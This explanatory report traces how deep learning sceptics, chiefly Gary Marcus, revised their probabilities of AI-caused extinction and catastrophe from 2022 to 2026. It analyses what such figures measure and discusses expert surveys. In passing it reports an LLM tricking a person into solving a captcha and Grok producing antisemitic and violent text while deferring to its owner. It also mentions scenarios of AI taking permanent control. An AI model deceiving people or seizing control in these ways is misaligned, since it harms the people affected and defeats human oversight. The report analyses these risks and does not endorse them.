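# How prominent deep learning sceptics changed their estimates of AI catastrophe and extinction, 2022 to 2026

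## What the probabilities measure and who the sceptics are

Deep learning is the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence (AI), but a handful of well-known scientists doubt that it will lead to general intelligence. Between 2022 and 2026, most of them spoke about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a lesser catastrophe. A few gave numbers, while others offered comparisons or argued that nobody should give a number. Some of their answers changed over the four years.

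Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the clearest case, because he put a figure on his view and then revised it. In May 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who argued that AI was likely to bring doom. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recalled that in May he had thought outright doom "vanishingly unlikely", and put his new figure at "maybe 3%". In September 2026 a former employee of two AI companies warned on American television that humanity might be gone in five years. That month, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers that they need not worry about that scenario.

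By his own account, he changed his mind between May and July 2025. Whether he changed it again by September 2026 is much less clear. The 3 percent estimate had no time period attached, while the later article was about extinction by 2030, so a person could consistently hold both views. To tell whether his view changed, one has to know what each statement referred to.

### The critics and their doubts

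Deep learning is the training of neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the network's outputs fit the data. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans at most of those tasks.

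A deep learning sceptic is someone who doubts that deep learning, or LLMs in particular, is enough to reach AGI. This view about capability doesn't directly imply a view about danger, and the critics below disagree a good deal about danger.

Marcus doubts that making LLMs bigger will turn them into AGI and thinks AI also needs explicit, rule-like reasoning. He is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and founded a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, according to the description of *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), the recording of the May debate. The title of his February 2025 article in Fortune includes the claim that pure scaling "has failed to produce AGI".

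Yann LeCun is harder to classify as a sceptic because he helped to create deep learning. He developed neural networks for recognising images in the 1980s and 1990s, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning. He doubts LLMs rather than neural networks in general. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text will not learn how the physical world works, and that this requires a different kind of neural network.

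Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could accumulate without limit. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that high test scores show human-like understanding. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, she told Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that a model that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do the other things one would expect of a person who passed it. Narayanan agreed that a lawyer's job isn't answering bar exam questions all day. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that gains on benchmarks quickly turn into power in the world. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted for decades that such programs could really think, until LLMs shook that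 belief in 2023.

### What a p(doom) leaves open

People in AI informally call a person's probability that AI ends in disaster their "p(doom)", but "doom" has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. On another episode of his podcast, Shapira asked the streamer Destiny for his p(doom). Destiny asked whether that meant AI destroying the whole planet, and over what timeframe. Shapira answered that doom was "a variable definition". Destiny then picked his own terms (no humans left within a hundred years, from AI or any other cause) and said less than 1 percent.

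Readers can compare two figures only if each speaker has said what outcome the figure refers to, what period it covers, what conditions it assumes, and whether it is an estimate at all.

Extinction is the death of every human being. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why people who study these risks usually want a wider category, existential catastrophe. A nuclear war might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to rule the world permanently. Humanity would survive in both cases, but the loss might be nearly as bad as extinction. Greaves also allows that extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if some equally intelligent and sentient successor replaced humans. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good, belongs in the wider category.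 A disaster that kills hundreds of millions and is followed by recovery generally counts as neither extinction nor existential catastrophe, although it is much closer to what Marcus meant by catastrophe in 2023, when he gave it a separate and higher figure.

Sources that repeat an estimate also sometimes change the outcome it refers to. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity faces a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, with AI the largest contributor. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the same figure, but as the probability of human extinction by 2100.

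Writers can just as easily misreport the period a probability covers. The television warning of September 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later changed the period to "by 2030". Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, but Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Anyone who expects the dangerous systems to arrive in the early 2030s could place most of the risk between those two dates.

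Estimates also differ in what they assume. Some people estimate the chance of disaster given everything that might happen, including the chance that superintelligence never arrives or that governments step in. Others assume that superintelligence gets built and ask what follows. In the same week as Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the remark alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction and the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly". Christiano gave no probability for his conditional forecast, and Amodei did not define a specific outcome.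 *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes an estimate of about 50 percent for extinction, with no period named, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also includes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because the estimates differ in these ways, the figures alone are not enough to rank these people by how pessimistic they are.

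Finally, a number printed beside a sceptic's name may not be that person's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks doom into a series of steps and gives each one a value to illustrate a type of outlook. It puts LeCun's name beside an outlook called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", with values such as 0.5 and 0.01 for the steps. These values illustrate the outlook and should not be quoted as LeCun's beliefs. Sincere estimates can also be rough. Hinton told CNN, according to Axios, that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

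Answers can differ widely even when beliefs don't, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher called Ruth gives a 40 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that someone does so by the end of 2030. If it is built, she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it soon kills everyone, a 15 percent chance that people survive but are permanently disempowered, and a further 20 percent chance of a disaster that kills at least 1 percent of the population but from which humanity recovers. If nobody builds superintelligence, she rules out the first two outcomes but still gives the third a 20 percent chance.

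| Question to Ruth | Her answer | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by the end of 2030? | 0.1% | 2% × 5% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100? | 2% | 40% × 5% |
| Extinction, if superintelligence is built? | 5% | stated directly |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100? | 8% | 40% × (5% + 15%) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, if superintelligence is built? | 20% | 5% + 15% |
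| Any of the three outcomes by 2100? | 28% | 40% × 40% + 60% × 20% |

Ruth's highest answer is 280 times her lowest. A reporter who heard the lowest in one interview and the highest in a later one would probably write that she had become alarmed.

The example also shows where scepticism about deep learning enters the sum. For any period, the probability of extinction from AI is

P(extinction) = P(S) × P(extinction | S) + P(not S) × P(extinction | not S),

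where S stands for someone building superintelligence within the period, and the bar means "on the assumption that". A person who thinks LLMs are a dead end will set P(S) low for the next few years. That leaves P(extinction | S) untouched, so a sceptic can consistently call superintelligence very dangerous and extinction by 2030 absurd. The second half of the sum matters as well, though Ruth sets it to zero. When Marcus raised his figure in July 2025 he was worried about an AI that was "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)" in the hands of a reckless owner, which is a way for AI to do enormous harm without being superintelligent.

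### What AI researchers have answered

These figures are usually compared with a survey that is now three years old. In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years. The 655 people who got this version of the question gave a mean of 14.4 percent and a median of 5 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large answers.

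Two other groups got slightly different questions. Without the 100-year limit, the median was again 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent. Extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction through AI advances of any kind, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. No respondent saw more than one of the three questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the narrower wording seems to have raised the answers when it should have lowered them. A shift of a few percentage points between two statements by one critic is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind if the question also changed.

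The answers behind the medians also vary very widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the answers to the question with no time limit and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Differences of definition are unlikely to explain all of this variation, since these respondents were answering the same question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, however skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, which may partly explain the variation.

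Marcus's 3 percent is a little lower than the researchers' 5 percent, but the comparison is rough. The researchers' figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, over a 100-year period. Marcus gave no time period, and he introduced his figure in an article that began by discussing literal extinction.

More recent surveys have mostly asked about something else. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. Assuming slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1 percent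 and 10 percent. The panel's median for the same outcome therefore varied by a factor of 125 depending on the period and the assumed rate of progress. Estimates also vary with the outcome. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12 percent by 2100 for a catastrophe of this size and 3 percent for extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

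The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the researchers' question for the audience of an event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began. The respondents had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the reworded question asked about "unimpeded" AI advances, which comes close to making the estimate conditional. In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could hold that policy preference with a p(doom) of 50 percent or of 1 percent, since even 1 percent is an intolerable risk by the standards of aviation or medicine.

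### Why a critic's statements might change

Differences in outcome, period and condition may not fully explain why a critic sounds more or less worried than before. New evidence about AI systems, or about the people who control them, may have made disaster look more or less likely to the critic. The critic may also see a chance to win or block a law, and so stress the dangers that bear on it. Or public debate may have shifted, and the critic may be pushing back against whichever view has become most prominent, which changes the critic's emphasis but not necessarily the underlying estimate.

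## Gary Marcus, 2022 to 2024: extinction unlikely, catastrophe more likely

From 2022 to 2024, Marcus held that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity any time soon but could do terrible damage short of that. In 2023 he called the probability of such damage p(catastrophe) and said that catastrophe worried him more than extinction did. His views in these years are the baseline for his later figure of 3 percent.

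### Before ChatGPT

Marcus was open early on to the idea that machines could be dangerous. In PBS's *In Conversation with Gary Marcus on Robots and Spike Jonze's Her*, from around the time of the film's release in 2013, an interviewer asked him whether people should be afraid of robots, and he said he wasn't sure. He thought the stories about machines getting out of control might be fanciful, but said nobody had proved that they were. He wanted work on keeping robots safe to start "sooner rather than later", even though he thought robots that could do almost anything as well as people might be 50 or 100 years away.

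Marcus (2014) took a similar position in the Wall Street Journal article *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*. He granted that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point about the threat to humanity, but said that threat was many decades away. He thought the nearer danger was that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power.

By 2019 Marcus sounded more dismissive. In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, Violante asked him which of the problems in his book *Rebooting AI* kept him up at night. Marcus said it was how much people worried about "unlikely scenarios (like robots taking over the world)" when they could have been making AI trustworthy enough for driverless cars or the care of old people. This doesn't establish that he had changed his mind since 2014, because the first interviewer had asked whether to fear robots at all, while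 Violante asked which current problem was the worst. Someone who thinks a takeover is possible but distant could give both answers.

In April 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marcus told Hendrix (2022), in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, that misinformation was probably what he personally worried about most. He said that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, was bad at detecting falsehoods and very good at producing them. A troll farm could type in a few sentences and get a hundred variations, which would be harder to filter out than a hundred copies. He added that he singled this problem out because he thought he might be able to help with it, so his focus on it doesn't show that he ranked it above every other risk. He was hopeful about the distant future, saying that in a hundred years AI might turn out to be the best thing that ever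 happened to humanity.

ChatGPT made Marcus more urgent about the same worry. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, an essay of December 2022, he called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He wrote that they made things up, that anyone could automate them, and that they cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 election, he noted, whereas a custom-trained model now cost less than $500,000 to buy outright. The essay doesn't mention human extinction. The one danger he called "literally existential" was to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, which ChatGPT's users had been flooding with wrong answers. As he recalled in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he also predicted in WIRED that month that 2023 would bring the first death related to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide.

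### The 1 percent in the tweet

In an interview that CBS published on 25 March 2023, a journalist asked Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity". According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, Hinton laughed, put it somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable". Marcus amplified the remark on Twitter with a thought experiment that used a figure of 1 percent. Hundreds of people joined in, including Musk, and some speculated about what Marcus really believed.

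He answered within days in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*: "My beliefs have not in fact changed." Like LeCun, he still thought LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he didn't see machines that rapidly improve themselves as an immediate possibility. In the near term, he worried about what he called mediocre AI, unreliable systems that are widely deployed and have growing access to the outside world. His example was Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

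Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often amounts to access. He thought a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. OpenAI had recently observed an LLM tricking a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and Marcus thought a criminal could do a lot with such a system. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just published its concerns about fraud, propaganda and terrorism. Marcus went further than the Europol passages he quoted, writing that terrorists with LLMs and mass-produced propaganda might set off a nuclear war or deliberately spread pathogens worse than the one behind Covid. He thought many people could die, though perhaps not everyone.

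He then wrote that nobody had any idea how likely any of this was. He said the 1 percent in the tweet "was just a thought experiment", but added that "it's not 0%."

The 1 percent figure therefore can't serve as an early estimate of Marcus's p(doom). A chart showing 1 percent in March 2023 and 3 percent in July 2025 would wrongly suggest that his p(doom) had tripled. Even without his disclaimer, it would be unclear what outcome the 1 percent referred to, because the passage just before the disclaimer is about disasters that leave survivors.

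Marcus opened the same essay by saying that Hinton "has started to worry, and so have I", which seems to conflict with his claim that his beliefs had stayed the same. The two statements are consistent if he meant his beliefs about what LLMs are and where they lead, on which he was repeating what he had said in 2022. His worry had grown because LLMs had spread beyond laboratories. They could do little harm while they were laboratory curiosities, he wrote, but criminals had now heard of them and companies were connecting them to everything. He therefore saw more near-term danger in early 2023 than in 2022, though nothing he wrote in March implies a higher estimate for extinction. Misinformation was his reason for signing an open letter that week that called for a pause in AI development, according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023).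 His TED talk the following month, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), was again about truth and democracy.

### From "at least for now" to p(catastrophe)

In early June 2023 the news agency AFP asked Marcus about extinction, in an interview printed in the Taipei Times. "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," he said, because the scenarios weren't very concrete. He was more worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control very well, which carried many risks, "maybe not literally existential". He said someone might use AI to manipulate the markets and cause mayhem, Americans might blame the Russians, and the conflict might escalate into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. In the short term he worried most about democracy, because he expected whoever was better at spreading disinformation to win elections.

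Newspapers around the world ran the story, sometimes without all of his qualifications. The Star's headline was *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, but the article reports only that the threats may "currently" be overblown. Marcus had declined to sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk the week before, so readers could easily have thought he dismissed the idea entirely.

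Marcus set out his position more fully that summer in *p(doom)*, where he defined the term as the chance that humans go extinct soon, "say in the next hundred years". This was the clearest time period he gave in these years, but he described his own view more vaguely, saying he wasn't all that worried about extinction "anytime very soon". He found it hard to construct a realistic scenario of literal extinction, because people are resourceful and live all over the globe. Covid had been terrible but hadn't come remotely close to killing everyone, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would reach every human.

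He then introduced the second quantity, p(catastrophe). "Perhaps extinction is vanishingly unlikely," he wrote, but the chance of an incident that kills "(say) one percent or more of the population" seemed to him a lot higher. He didn't put a number on that chance. The 1 percent in this summer essay is a share of the population, whereas the 1 percent in his March tweet was a hypothetical probability.

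He retold the story of the markets in more detail. In it, criminals bet that share prices will fall, then use AI to bring down the American power grid and the internet so that the bet pays off. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict that follows escalates into a full-scale war.

Near the end he restated the contrast using conditional probabilities. People in the field argue a great deal about p(doom | superintelligence), the chance of doom if superintelligence exists. Marcus wanted them to worry about p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption), whatever they thought of the first. He said uncontrollable superintelligence had a "lowish (?)" probability and might not be the most important risk for policy. He was more worried, for example, about mediocre AI in charge of military strategy.

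Marcus was still not sure that superintelligence would be safe. He wrote that nobody knew whether very smart machines would try to dominate people, and he accused LeCun of assuming the answer. On The Good Fight, the political scientist Yascha Mounk's podcast, Marcus discussed why he thought that superior AI might eventually pose a serious threat to humanity, even though the industry was on the wrong path to building it.

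### The book of 2024

Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley* in September 2024. The publisher warned in its description that AI could lead to "the downfall of democracy, or even our extinction", but Marcus did not include extinction among the four main problems he named in the introduction, which a bookseller put online as *An Excerpt from Taming Silicon Valley*. He wrote that generative AI was unreliable, and that the companies building it behaved less responsibly than they talked, exaggerated what it could do, and were gathering too much power.

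When Marcus did discuss extinction, he was blunter than he had been the year before. In a chapter that Fortune published as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), he accused technology companies of pretending that their AI was powerful enough to be on the verge of wiping everyone out, and said it was not. He argued that talk of imminent doom raised share prices by making the products sound smarter than they were, and drew attention away from misinformation and other present harms that the companies didn't know how to fix. He wrote that none of the companies had described a plausible and concrete way for such doom to happen "anytime soon".

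Marcus was more careful in conversation. When Hendrix (2024) asked him in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* why the industry did so little about the harms it caused, he brought up scenarios in which AI takes over the world and said, "I can't say those are impossible, but they're not our pressing concerns." He thought it was good that some people investigated them. In the book, he conceded that the alignment problem "remains unsolved". Michael Rosen quoted that phrase with disapproval in *AI in the Crosshairs*, his review for the Washington Free Beacon.

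Marcus's tone changed a good deal after the summer of 2023. In the essay on p(doom), he defended people who worry about extinction against ridicule, which he compared to the way early climate warnings were treated. In the book, he attacked companies for exploiting the same worry. But I can find no belief about extinction that he held in 2023 and had dropped by 2024. In both years he thought extinction soon was very unlikely, wouldn't call it impossible, and cared more about other harms.

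### Why separate the two?

A disaster that kills everyone has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations. A disaster can kill 1 percent of humanity without reaching the other 99 percent. Extinction is therefore harder to cause than the ratio of the death tolls alone would indicate, because the last survivors are the most isolated and have had the most warning. Marcus's point doesn't depend on a theory of machine intelligence, and it applies to pandemics and nuclear wars as much as to AI.

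His point about power gives a second reason, which fits best with his doubts about deep learning. Those doubts lower his estimate of the chance of extinction through superintelligence in the next few years, but they don't lower p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption) in the same way. Widespread adoption was already under way by the summer of 2023, so the condition was nearly met. A sceptic could think LLMs were a scientific dead end and still expect people to give them control over things they shouldn't control.

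The market scenario shows how this might work without a machine smarter than a person. Someone who wants money and doesn't care about the consequences uses AI to help attack a network. The suspicion and weapons that follow come from people. Governments have wrongly blamed one another before. If damage depends more on access and human reactions than on intelligence, the sensible precautions are different, and they can start before anyone has settled when AGI will arrive.

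### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Marcus's threshold of 1 percent of the population meant about 80 million deaths in 2023, when the world had about 8 billion people. He put the toll of Covid at about 1 in 1,000, or 8 million deaths, which is a tenth of that threshold. Estimates based on excess deaths are higher but still far below 80 million. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive, so it would meet the threshold.

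| | Share of humanity killed | Deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Covid, by Marcus's figure | 0.1% | 8 million |
| Marcus's threshold for a catastrophe | 1% | 80 million |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold | 10% | 800 million |
| Extinction | 100% | 8 billion |

Each row is ten times the one above it, except that extinction also leaves no survivors to recover. A forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe as the institute defines it could, without contradiction, give a much higher chance of catastrophe as Marcus defines it.

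The threshold is high enough to exclude most of what Marcus was writing about. A stolen election, a wave of fraud or another pandemic on the scale of Covid wouldn't count. In the story of the markets, the blackout alone would have to kill nearly one American in four to qualify, so the incident becomes a catastrophe only because of the war. Marcus seems to have found the definition too narrow. Later in the same essay he wrote that "clearly you can have catastrophe without mass death", and gave the example of poor children stuck with unreliable AI tutors while rich families hire human ones. That may well be a serious injustice, but it can't count towards a probability that he had just defined by the number of deaths.

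### Where the distinction gets weaker

Extinction and catastrophe aren't alternatives. An incident that kills everyone also kills more than 1 percent, so p(catastrophe) has to be at least as high as the probability of extinction by any such incident. Leaving aside slower routes, such as a gradual collapse in births, one can write

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe).

Extinction can be vanishingly unlikely while catastrophe is a real prospect only if a tiny share of catastrophes would end in extinction. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and 1 catastrophe in 100 ends in extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. If 1 in 4 does, the chance is 2.5 percent, which few people would call vanishingly small.

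In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimates were 12 percent for catastrophe and 3 percent for extinction, which would make extinction about a quarter of the catastrophe risk. The campaign group PauseAI also lists both figures among its p(doom) estimates. The ratio is rough, since the two medians may reflect different experts' views, and the institute's threshold for catastrophe was ten times higher than Marcus's, which pushes the ratio up. It also covers both cases in which AI kills everyone directly and cases in which a smaller disaster leads to extinction. But these experts plainly didn't treat extinction as a negligible part of the danger. Marcus's argument about survivors is good evidence that some people would live through one war or one pandemic, but weaker evidence about what would happen to them afterwards, with no power, failing harvests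 and perhaps a second disaster.

Marcus's two terms also leave out permanent disempowerment, which needs no deaths. If AI systems took control for good and kept humans comfortable, the result would be neither extinction nor one of Marcus's catastrophes, though it would be an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to estimate the danger by looking at classes of cases that might resemble the arrival of AGI. He put the chance that AGI would control resources that humans now control at between 5 and 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He called the exercise rough, and the wide range supports that. More relevant here, he found that the expected degree of AI control was well above the odds of extinction.

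The omission is surprising, since control was one of his themes. "The real issue is control," he wrote in March 2023, and that summer he asked whether very smart machines would dominate people. He may have left that outcome out because his doubts about LLMs made it seem remote. Those doubts would justify giving it a low probability, but the scheme should still include it.

PauseAI notes that "doom" can also mean something short of extinction, such as a large part of the population dying from a biological weapon that AI created or a nuclear war that AI caused. Under that definition, the war in Marcus's story counts as doom, and his p(doom) in 2023 would have been higher than his remarks about extinction suggest.

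The story also leaves it unclear how much AI is to blame. It has about five steps: criminals use AI to mount an attack, the attack brings down both the grid and the internet, Washington blames Moscow, fighting starts, and the fighting grows into a war that kills 80 million people. If each step had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1 in 32, and 50% looks too high for several of the steps. Marcus could fairly reply that he had "a LOT of scenarios" in mind and that many unlikely paths can add up to a substantial risk. But in this scenario AI is needed only for the first step, and both an attack on a power grid and an accidental nuclear war could happen without it. AI policy should depend on how much risk AI adds to existing dangers, and his definition doesn't separate the added risk from the existing one.

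Marcus doubted extinction mainly because he couldn't think of a convincing way for it to happen. He acknowledged the weakness of this reasoning in his essay on p(doom), writing that "poverty-of-the-imagination arguments don't have a great track record." He pointed out that people had failed to imagine heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, and that nobody in 1990 had foreseen social networks with a billion users. He also offered a faintly imaginable route to extinction, in which malicious people use AI to create new toxins and the plan goes wrong.

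This unusually candid concession greatly weakens "vanishingly unlikely", at least over a hundred years. It is also in tension with the book, where he criticised the companies because none of them had described a concrete route to doom. The words "anytime soon" partly resolve the problem. Most of the technology that could matter within five years already exists or is in development, so if informed people still can't describe a route, that is some evidence that there isn't one over that period, though it is hardly evidence at all over a century. The argument therefore works for the claim he made in 2024 but not for p(doom) as he had defined it in 2023.

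### The number he didn't give

Marcus gave no probability for p(catastrophe) in the essay that introduced it, and he doesn't seem to have given one elsewhere in these three years. He did argue in that essay that even rough estimates could help with policy. He praised Katja Grace's talk *Will AI end everything* (2023), in which she worked her way to a 19 percent chance of doom and then told the audience not to take the figure too seriously because she might change it the next day. He also mentioned an online calculator that turns a reader's guesses into a personal p(doom), but he didn't report his own result.

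The gap does not matter for some purposes. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student whom Marcus had consulted, explained why in a comment he reposted as *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*. Englander's first step is to ask at what probabilities a decision would change. If a government would do the same thing at any probability between 10 and 90 percent, it only needs to know that the true figure lies in that range. Marcus wanted regulation of AI already in use, and he could reasonably think that any plausible p(catastrophe) was high enough to justify it.

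But Marcus also claimed that catastrophe was the more pressing worry, and whether it was depends on the probabilities and death tolls. Extinction would kill a hundred times as many people as a catastrophe that only just meets his threshold, so by expected deaths, such a catastrophe is the larger concern only if p(catastrophe) is more than a hundred times p(doom). For example, a 1 percent chance of the catastrophe and a 0.01 percent chance of extinction both come to 800,000 expected deaths. Bigger catastrophes would lower the ratio, while giving weight to the generations that extinction would prevent would raise it, perhaps enormously. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing every human being would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Marcus's estimate for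 extinction in 2023 was surely far below 5 percent, but he didn't say how far below, or how much higher he meant when he called p(catastrophe) "a lot higher".

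## Gary Marcus, 2025 and 2026: a rise to 3 percent and what followed

On 15 May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira for about two hours. Shapira billed the episode, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, as a debate about whether p(doom), the probability that AI will end in doom, is approximately 50 percent or less than 1 percent. "Less than 1 percent" could mean 0.9 percent or one in a million, so we can't infer Marcus's exact starting estimate from it.

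Two months later, Marcus gave two reasons why he had thought extinction so unlikely. Humans are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are remarkably resourceful, so he could imagine AI killing some of them but not all. He also didn't expect AI to be malicious, at least any time soon. Many extinction scenarios struck him as contrived, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI that is told to make paper clips and turns everything in the universe, including people, into them.

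Marcus mainly feared bad human actors. He thought most of their attacks, such as one with a homemade biological weapon, would do a lot of damage but could then be stopped. He recalled that in May catastrophe had seemed "likely" to him, which is stronger than anything he had written about it in 2023.

### Eleven conditions and one man

The July essay, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, centres on a list of what it might take "to really screw up the planet". Most of its eleven items describe a person who is extremely powerful, with reach across the entire planet. This person has substantial influence over what the world reads and hears, a large number of devoted followers, leverage over governments, people on the ground in much of the world and a desire for military contracts. The person is also impulsive, disregards conventional norms, and is either malicious towards humanity or recklessly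 indifferent to it. The only two items about AI are that the person has a massively empowered AI and has incomplete or poor control over it.

Marcus thought such a person already existed, and named Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok language models.

The list explains why Marcus could change his mind without giving up his reasons from May. He had assumed that somebody would stop a bad actor before the damage became total. In practice, this is usually done by a government or a public that has noticed what is happening. Someone with leverage over governments and influence over what the public hears is much harder to stop than a criminal with a home laboratory. Marcus doesn't state this step, but without something like it the list would be irrelevant to extinction.

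### The events of July 2025

Marcus wrote that several connected events over a few days had changed his beliefs. They differ a good deal in what they show.

At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk wondered whether advanced AI would be bad or good for humanity. He said it would most likely be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome because he would at least "like to be alive to see it happen". Marcus found this really frightening, and thought Musk had basically admitted that he didn't know how to control his own AI. That reads too much into the remark, because Musk doesn't mention control in the words Marcus quotes. The remark is better evidence of indifference, which is also on the list. Marcus contrasted it with Musk's warning at MIT in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

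Marcus also cited the behaviour of Grok, which by his account had been producing antisemitic abuse, praise for Hitler and sexually violent text for days while xAI failed to stop it. He pointed out that most other major LLMs don't do this unless somebody works hard to get around their safeguards. The episode was therefore evidence about xAI more than about language models in general, and it gave him no reason to think LLMs were closer to AGI.

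xAI published an explanation of what became known as the "MechaHitler" incident. As Marcus read it, about three tiny changes had produced huge effects that nobody at the company predicted, and he inferred that xAI's main method of alignment was trial and error. He read Musk's own posts as a plan to train the next model only on material that Musk approved of. Grok already searched for Musk's opinion before answering some questions, including one about pizza. So the system deferred to its owner in odd ways and still embarrassed him.

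Marcus also thought xAI had either skipped the usual safety checks or done them poorly. He relied on Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic who had disclosed the conflict of interest. Developers routinely attack their own models to find faults before a release, which they call red-teaming, and publish the results in documents called model cards. Marcus doubted that even the industry's standard measures would be enough.

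Finally, on the morning Marcus was writing, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok, which supplied the military connection on his list. He added that LLMs might eventually command drones and even nuclear weapons. That would go far beyond the department's use of a chatbot, and he offered no evidence that anyone had begun moving toward it.

Much of the list had already been true weeks earlier, in May, when Musk had the same fortune, followers and social network. Marcus wrote that the events had "crystallized" something for him, which suggests he was partly seeing familiar facts as a dangerous combination for the first time.

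### What is the 3 percent a probability of?

Near the end of the essay, Marcus put his estimate at "maybe 3%", which he said was much higher than it had been a month earlier. It is not entirely clear which outcome he meant, because he began with the chance that humans "literally go extinct", his list is about wrecking the planet, and his last sentence is about an AI that causes "significant harm to the world".

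Marcus's 3 percent is best read as an estimate of extinction, or something very near it. As an estimate of significant harm, it would have been a sharp fall, since he had thought catastrophe likely in May. His reasons for not going higher also begin with human resourcefulness and diversity, which are reasons to expect survivors.

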